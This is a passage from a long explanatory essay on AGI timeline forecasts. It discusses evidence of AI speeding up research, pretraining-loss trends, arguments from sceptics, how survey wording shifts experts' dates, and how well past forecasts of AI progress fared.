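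Tadepalli thinks the high figures are implausible. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best models. Tadepalli doubts its researchers would agree. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff to use frontier AI rather than GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3x over GPT-5.2. The speed-up over working without AI must be larger, because GPT-5.2 was already a useful assistant, but it still seems unlikely to be anywhere near 12x.

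Tadepalli suggests that growth in the computing power used for experiments could be another cause. METR ruled out training compute but not experiment compute. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling the normal growth rate of experiment compute would by itself speed up overall progress by 1.24x. Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more, because experiments are more valuable when researchers can do more with them. It is also unclear why Google DeepMind has recently caught up with its rivals' public models when its results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. Perhaps AI assistance isn't yet decisive, or DeepMind is still behind on the models it hasn't released.

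Even so, the report surprised well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration was five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. They now give a 35–65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

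Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, the "pretraining loss" of its models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in huge amounts of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured this loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

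*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means the typical probability a model gave to the correct token had been rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

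This doesn't mean AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though the models became far more capable. Most of that progress came from post-training, which the loss doesn't measure. The recent pace looks so fast partly because the loss had been falling so slowly before.

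gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation than AI-driven research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. The sudden fall may therefore show OpenAI catching up on delayed work, with plenty of spare computing power for the models that followed. The timing fits, and if gw is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up. Anyone who believes that AI is driving the change should expect it to last.

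The measurement is also in doubt. The test sample was small, and Toby Ord worried that the graph's shape might be an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. If the figures don't correct for this, early progress may look slower than it was. For example, if the true early rate were 0.044 a year, the recent pace would be 3.5 times the early rate instead of seven times.

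Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

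### The first-step fallacy

Faster progress brings AGI closer only if current methods can lead to it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that AI researchers took this for granted. He called the mistake the first-step fallacy and credited the idea to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation in the 1950s and then lost faith in it. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The monkey does get closer with every metre, and might climb at a steady rate, but it can't go higher than the top of the tree.

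This argument can show that one method is a dead end, but not that the goal is far away. In his best-known example, from 1960, Bar-Hillel asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for a toy box. The translator has to know that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought that a machine would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge to make such choices, and that giving it one was hopeless. He was right about the translation programs of his day, which never learned to make them. But language models, which are built in a completely different way, now handle the sentence easily.

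Some progress in AI may not lead to AGI. A monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon, but it solves none of the problems that a rocket has to solve, such as how to carry enough fuel. Progress is more likely to lead to AGI if it reduces the obstacles that sceptics consider hardest, and if AI gets better at tasks that nobody trained it for. If every new ability needs its own human breakthrough, past progress is a poor guide to the time remaining.

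By these standards, the results of 2026 count against the objection, though not decisively. AI made rapid progress on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and an internal OpenAI model proved a famous result about fluid flow, a task very different from predicting the next word. But success is easy to define in both cases, because games have fixed rules and people can check a proof. Progress has been weaker where success is harder to define, as in designing new AI evaluations.

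METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a more direct answer to Dreyfus. The AI programs of the 1960s did not help researchers invent better AI. If current models do, they could help people find a new method even if the present one is a dead end. But they would have to help with original ideas as well as well-specified tasks, and METR's public evidence is mostly about well-specified tasks.

### How hard the last part is

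Even if a method can lead all the way to AGI, the hardest work may come last. Bar-Hillel thought that the distance from not doing something at all to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the distance from doing it badly to doing it well. Karpathy learned a similar lesson from self-driving cars, which gave impressive demonstrations decades before they could carry passengers without a driver. He calls this the "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work as the first.

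This argument is compatible with METR's steady exponential trend. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. If that chance falls to a tenth, which adds a nine, the agent can complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth in task length at about tenfold a year, so AI has been gaining roughly one nine a year on METR's tasks. At that rate, a job that needs two more nines would be two years away, and one that needs six more would be six years away. Nobody knows how quickly AI is adding nines on work that doesn't resemble METR's tasks.

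Tadepalli's doubts about the step from automated AI research to expert-level AI in other fields matter most here. Suppose that at the old pace AI would have needed 4 more years to master work that computers can check, and 12 more years to master everything else. If it learns both at the same time, AGI is 12 years away. Doubling the pace on the checkable work alone doesn't change that date, but doubling it on everything would bring AGI forward by 6 years. METR's report is good evidence of faster progress on checkable work and much weaker evidence of faster progress on everything.

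In their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think AI's effects would not change suddenly at any level of ability, even AGI. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which obviously changed what its builders could do. Companies have to find uses for a new technology and reorganise their work around it, and in areas such as medicine they also have to show that it is safe. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to rebuild them to suit electric motors.

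The argument makes sense for the economy as a whole, but less so for AI companies. Their engineers can start using a new model before its release, without waiting for customers or regulators. The feedback loop that Kokotajlo expects needs only a few such companies to adopt AI quickly, so slow adoption by hospitals and law firms wouldn't delay it much. Slow adoption there would delay the loop if AI could learn the remaining abilities only from experience in those workplaces, which is close to what Tadepalli suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's view doesn't depend on AI research being slow, so METR's findings are less reason to revise it than to revise Erdil's.

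### How far the camps have converged

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observed in April 2025 that "long" timelines had become much shorter. People who expected AGI to take a long time used to mean many decades, if it happened at all, but by 2025 prominent sceptics were talking about 10 or 20 years. She argued that anyone who rejects the most dramatic forecasts may still be predicting one of the biggest changes in history within the careers of people now working.

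Since then the gap has narrowed further in some respects. Karpathy's decade would end in 2035, and Erdil's median is 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor, who estimate 50 years or more for many jobs, remain much further away. But in their joint essay with contributors to *AI 2027*, they agreed that if strong AGI were developed and deployed this decade, AI would no longer be a normal technology. The two sides disagree much more about whether this will happen than about what it would mean.

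The most worried forecasters have also revised their dates, so the camps still disagree. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, November 2026) reported experts' warnings that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Tadepalli finds it suspicious that people's updates have been so lopsided. This may be a fair complaint about the reaction to METR's report, but in December 2025 the *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates several years later because they thought the evidence required it.

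Kokotajlo and Erdil now agree that their probabilities aren't hugely different and that society needs a serious plan either way. Their remaining disagreement should soon become easier to judge. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. If it does, and learning on the job and other missing abilities follow within months, he will have been right that automated research rapidly accelerates AI progress. Erdil's slower route will look much more likely if those abilities still take years after AI research is automated.

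## What experts predict, and how the wording changes the answer

Kokotajlo and Erdil have explained their forecasts at length, so other people can argue with their reasons. Few AI researchers do that. To find out what the rest of the field expects, a research project called AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The researchers' answers are hard to use as dates because seemingly minor changes to the question shifted the answers by decades.

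### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It got 352 responses in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023 it expanded the survey from two conferences to five conferences and a journal. It emailed about 20,000 people, offered each of them $50, and got 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%.

The survey asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) means that machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" (FAOL) means the same for every occupation. Both questions told respondents to think about what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt. Both also told them to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported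 these combined forecasts from 2023:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| FAOL | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

These forecasts are now three years old. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024 and titled its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so the dates have probably moved earlier again.

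A response rate of 15% would bias the results if the people who replied had unusual opinions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, notes that a similar survey of AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%, and that her invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". One known bias makes the predicted dates slightly too late, because people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

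### Every task, but not every job

A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job. Yet the 2023 forecast for machines that can do every job (FAOL) is 69 years later than the one for machines that can do every task (HLMI). The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it. Some respondents may have answered the FAOL question as if it asked when companies would actually replace their workers. This would be an easy mistake. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, even though the question told people to ignore deployment.

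The HLMI question also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the FAOL question didn't. This difference can't plausibly explain such a large gap, although people who answered the FAOL question may have been allowing for wars or other disasters. Among respondents asked for the probability within a set number of years, the average chance of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7%, compared with 12.3% for FAOL. If disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to expect, on average, a 65% chance that some disaster would prevent automation in that time.

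Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when AI could take over four particular occupations, including their own. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043 was 10%. The median chance of HLMI by 2043 was 30% when respondents had to give a probability for that year. HLMI covers "every task", including everything an AI researcher does, so the chance for the researcher's job should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. This inconsistency in the answers about a single job counts against the review's suggestion that respondents may have imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, after AI could do everything else.

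This suggests that answers change as soon as people think about a whole job. A researcher who pictures her own job may think of the parts that AI does badly, while "every task" brings nothing as specific to mind. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often named one in computer and mathematical work. Perhaps people find it hardest to imagine a machine doing the job they know best.

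### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of its questions. It gave half of the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely (the "fixed-probabilities" wording). It asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years (the "fixed-years" wording).

A person with a settled forecast would give equivalent answers to both. If I think there is an even chance of rain by Thursday, it shouldn't matter whether you ask me for the day or for the probability. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the raw answers from 2023, and the medians don't match:

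| Years after the survey | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | not asked | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | not asked | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

People asked to name a year put the even chance at 2043, 20 years away, while those asked to name a probability put it at 2063, 40 years away. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern after combining all the answers, with an even chance by roughly 2040 under the first wording and 2057 under the second. They don't know which wording is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight, which produced the well-known 2047 forecast.

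The effect also appears with less unusual milestones than HLMI. When respondents were asked how likely it was that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But when they were asked for the year by which this was 50% likely, about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier.

Nobody has shown why the wording matters so much. One possible reason is that asking when HLMI will be 90% likely seems to assume that it will become 90% likely. People may be reluctant to answer with a very large number, but they can answer zero when asked for the chance of HLMI within ten years.

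Asking more people wouldn't remove the effect of the wording. Averages of many rough guesses are often quite accurate because people's errors partly cancel. The HLMI question had 1,714 respondents, or around 850 for each wording, which is plenty for this. But a wording that leads most people to give earlier dates also makes the average earlier.

### Combining thousands of answers

Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year.

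Some people answered that a milestone would never reach a given probability, and AI Impacts recorded these answers as 100 million years. This makes a simple average misleading, since the average time until FAOL is 50% likely is 784,000 years, although the median answer is 70.

Adamczewski used the median probability for each year instead of the average. To see why this matters, suppose five experts give these chances of HLMI:

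| | Five experts' answers | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2040 | 1%, 2%, 5%, 50%, 90% | 30% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 10%, 80%, 95%, 99%, 100% | 77% | 95% |

A few confident people raise the average probability in the early years, and a few doubters lower it in the later years. The median is less sensitive to both groups, so it makes early arrival look less likely and eventual arrival more likely than the average does. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he checked.

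He also pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers because, he argued, they concern nearly the same event and people had mostly reported only the earlier date. With both changes, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. In the published HLMI forecast, it reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. The same survey can therefore support a median of 2047 or 2073, depending on how its answers are analyzed.

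Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the average, but he is much more confident that a summary should show how much experts disagree. For full automation by 2048, the middle half of his sample gave chances between 1% and 60%. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The average then describes a view that few people hold, while the median can jump from one cluster to the other when a few people change their minds. He recommends giving two points on the curve instead of only the year in the middle.

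### When a panel will agree that AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the same people answer new questions in each round. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). The eighth round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, before METR reported on the acceleration at Anthropic.

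The 2050 forecast that Lee compared with Benaich's "AGI 2027" comes from this round. Besides the limits on tasks and cost that Lee described, the AI must be commercially available and meet the standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). (A footnote to the same post describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a higher bar.)

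The median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone would come before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to drop the condition and report that experts expect AGI by 2050. But if there is a one-in-five chance that it doesn't come this century, every probability has to shrink:

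| By | If it comes before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Overall, the experts give AGI an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s. This date is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

The institute asked for the chance that more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, so the forecasts also depend on how panelists expect their colleagues to judge it. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will argue about it for five years should answer 2045. Such a delay is plausible, given how much experts disagreed over GPT-6 Astra when they all had the same test results. The remaining 20% includes both the possibilities that AGI doesn't arrive this century and that it arrives but most of the panel won't accept it.

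Asking in this way gives at least a clear rule for deciding whether a forecast came true, since experts will vote on it. But the answers are easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute announced that experts gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, when they had actually estimated what share of the panel would say that the state of AI was closest to that scenario. After critics objected, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

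The two statements can mean very different things. Suppose an expert is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". She answers 23%, though she sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Another expert thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, so his best estimate of the share is also 23%.

The AGI question in the eighth round asks for a probability, so it avoids this mistake. But the institute has seen even larger wording effects than AI Impacts has. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points to a 2023 survey in which the wording changed people's estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues describe what seems to be the same result, in which college graduates gave much lower estimates of the risk from AI after seeing examples of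 the odds of other unlikely events. These were members of the public guessing at tiny probabilities, so AI researchers forecasting a year would probably be harder to influence.

### Metaculus and the panel

Forecasters on Metaculus give much earlier dates. In February 2026, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a median date of 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 the median had been 50 years away, but over the year to February 2026 both the 25% and median dates moved two years later.

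Some of the difference from the panel must come from definitions. The panel's version of AGI has to beat very good professionals in every non-physical occupation, at a limited price, and then convince most of a group of experts. The Metaculus version has four conditions, and 80,000 Hours thinks an AI could easily meet them without being able to do most remote jobs. They don't test whether it can work independently for long periods or produce new scientific insights. However, the Metaculus definition is stricter in requiring general robotic abilities, which the panel's definition leaves out.

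The people matter too. 80,000 Hours compares three groups that all used the Metaculus definition:

| Group | Date of forecast | 25% chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | February 2026 | 2029 |
| Samotsvety, a group of especially successful superforecasters | 2023 | About 2029 |
| 33 superforecasters | 2022 | About 2048 |

Even with the same definition, the dates differ by nearly 20 years. Part of the gap comes from timing, since the last group answered before ChatGPT came out. Samotsvety had also thought much more about AI, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in it.

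The best way to measure the effect of the definition would be to put both questions to the same people, or to random halves of one group. Nobody seems to have done this with the panel's definition and Metaculus's. The closest thing is the AI Impacts comparison between HLMI and FAOL, where two descriptions of almost the same event produced dates 69 years apart. Definitions alone could easily explain the 17 years between 2033 and 2050. But as the table shows, the difference could also come mostly from who was asked, so we can learn little from it about whether either group is wrong.

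Expectations also differ widely between AI companies and the public. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The staff know more about unreleased models, but they also chose to work at an AI company and may profit if it does well.

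Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Most thought that automating AI research was among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But they disagreed about when it would happen, and academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

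### Do experts have a date in mind?

The wording effects suggest that many researchers don't have a date in mind before they open the survey and come up with one in response to the question. This wouldn't be surprising, since the whole survey takes about a quarter of an hour and only about 10% of respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

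AI Impacts also asked some respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much", yet the actual forecasts ranged from a few years to centuries. Researchers presumably don't often compare dates with their colleagues, or more of them would know how far apart they were.

But the experts aren't picking numbers at random. The combined HLMI forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, even though the respondents were mostly different people. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the forecast moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That shift was larger than the wording effect in at least one sense, because even the wording that produced later dates in 2023 put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 for both wordings combined in 2022.

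Forecasts for the full automation of labor (FAOL) also became shorter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported median forecasts from 2016 of 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for a 50% chance and 200 years for a 90% chance. In 2023 the medians for the same probabilities were 40, 70 and 100 years.

So researchers seem to have a general sense of how fast AI is moving, which changes with the evidence, but no settled way to turn it into a year. If so, a change between two surveys with the same wording is better evidence than the date in either one. Even these changes need careful interpretation, because a vague impression that AI is speeding up can move a distant date by many years without much changing what people expect soon. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, while forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year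 earlier on average.

Grace considers the forecasts rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable. She defends asking for them anyway, because a government deciding whether to regulate AI is already relying on a guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of researchers are often better than those of whoever is in charge. The surveys are also good evidence of what experts don't rule out. As 80,000 Hours argues, if 30% of experts said your plane was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't, you wouldn't treat their disagreement as a reason to board.

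For that purpose, the early part of the forecast matters more than the median, and it depends less on whether the question asks about "tasks" (HLMI) or "occupations" (FAOL). The dates given for a 50% chance of each are 69 years apart, but the dates for a 20% chance are 20 years apart (2031 and 2051), and those for a 10% chance are 10 years apart (2027 and 2037).

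## How past forecasts have fared

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of their dates have passed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be more or less solved within a generation. Chess took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and the theorem arguably took until 2026.

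In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI, drawn from a collection of 257 predictions about AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed. Someone with no idea when AGI will arrive might honestly say "about 20 years" in any decade, so the pattern may come from ignorance as much as from hype.

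The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 gave probabilities for specific milestones instead of a single year, and did much better. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one result fell outside their 90% intervals, because AI still hadn't beaten people at the video game Angry Birds. One miss in a dozen or so milestones is about what to expect from well-calibrated intervals.

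### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters underestimated progress more consistently once language models began to improve quickly. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes forecasts its author had commissioned of AI scores on MATH, a set of contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams that go up to postgraduate level. After a year, the actual scores were so high that the forecasters had thought them very unlikely.

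In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Hadshar explains in a write-up with the institute that participants spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another, and stopped updating their answers a month before ChatGPT came out. In its notes, one team weighed recent progress against some 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed to allow for the difficulties, and treated those failures as a reason for caution.

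By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks and competitions. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
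| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were far from independent, since they all depended on language models getting better, so it's fairer to count them as one big surprise than as four. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'.

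The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group expected. The forecasters don't seem to have been pessimistic about technology in general, and someone who had learned from the climate questions to expect slower progress would have done even worse on AI.

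Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions suited these rules because they asked about unlikely events or things that change slowly. On the AI questions, though, assuming no change would have been a terrible strategy. Everyone's forecasts combined were much more accurate than individual ones, but they still didn't beat extending the trend.

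### Who underestimated recent progress

Todd compared forecasts, including his own, with results over the 18 months to October 2026. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel in August 2025 and calls the forecasts he made there "rushed".

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
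| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most panelists: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

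Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve. On the first two measures, Todd was more optimistic than most panelists but still expected much slower progress than occurred. His time horizon forecast of 6 hours by the end of 2026 was better, and seemed on track in October.

In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked pretty well.

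The forecasts were slow partly because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. The panel seems to have done something similar as late as spring 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had measured before the recent acceleration. At one doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos on May 8, before the survey had closed.

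These people underestimated AI, but another group did well over much of the same period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
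| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median respondent expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, while Todd, forecasting more than half a year later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. But the respondents weren't typical. They came mostly through the social media posts and newsletter of a group that explains AI progress, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so their forecasts should do well in a year of fast progress.

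Revenue grew faster than even the survey's respondents expected. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but that error explains only part of the miss. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure would have brought revenue to $19.2 billion, whereas the companies' revenue actually grew nearly fivefold.

Cotra entered the same survey and came third. She reports in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark and far too low on revenue, which she predicted would be about $17 billion. She points out that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmarks and overestimate usefulness. In 2025, then, well-informed enthusiasts were roughly right about AI's abilities but badly underestimated how much customers would pay for them.

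### Forecasts that came due too soon

Each year the LessWrong writer jessicata collects public predictions about AI and grades those that have come due. The ones about 2025 mostly overestimated progress. Elon Musk had said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, which jessicata graded "mostly false". Another person predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. A third forecast was that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best score was about 37%.

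We can't use this list to estimate how often forecasters in general are too early, because people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to be those who expect a lot to change, as jessicata acknowledges. Todd's comparison is less affected by this problem when it uses the panel, because the panel's members all answered the same questions.

Even a dated prediction can be hard to grade. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. jessicata marked this "false in the relevant sense", arguing that counting lines is not a useful measure. A commenter replied that Amodei probably meant lines of code. Another linked to an evaluation that found the claim false even for lines of code at Anthropic. Counting lines couldn't settle the argument because Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant.

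Forecasts of sudden economic change have done worst. Todd reports that, as he and most forecasters expected, AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment. The rapid growth in revenue is consistent with this, because a hundred billion dollars a year, though huge for two companies, is very little relative to the world economy.

It is unclear how to apply Todd's correction for company leaders to longer forecasts, because forecasts six months ahead fit two rules equally well. Leaders may tend to be up to a year early however far ahead they forecast, or things may take up to three times as long as leaders say. In 2025 Anthropic said that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027, a little under two years away. Under the first rule, the corrected date is late 2027 or early 2028. Under the second, it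 could be as late as 2030.

### The mathematics forecast

In December 2024, the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey estimated when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, roughly 30 years away, according to Todd. An internal OpenAI model solved such a problem 21 months later, in September 2026, when it found the proof about fluid flow mentioned earlier.

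In early October OpenAI released 372 more results at once, from a model that had tried about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Only 21% were counterexamples, so the model could do more than find exceptions to other people's conjectures. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

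The researchers whose median was 2054 may still have thought 2026 was possible. They gave half the probability to years before 2054, and some of that may have been on the next two years. Other forecasts are more informative. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. If the chance were the same each year, that would be about 6% a year. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

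Todd's mistake was partly about the capability gap. He thought problems that need a new idea might be much harder for AI than difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. If that had been true, a high score on FrontierMath would have meant little for open problems. He also didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. Someone who measured the gap between AI and research mathematicians in 2025, and shared his view of what the tests left out, would have concluded that the gap was wide.

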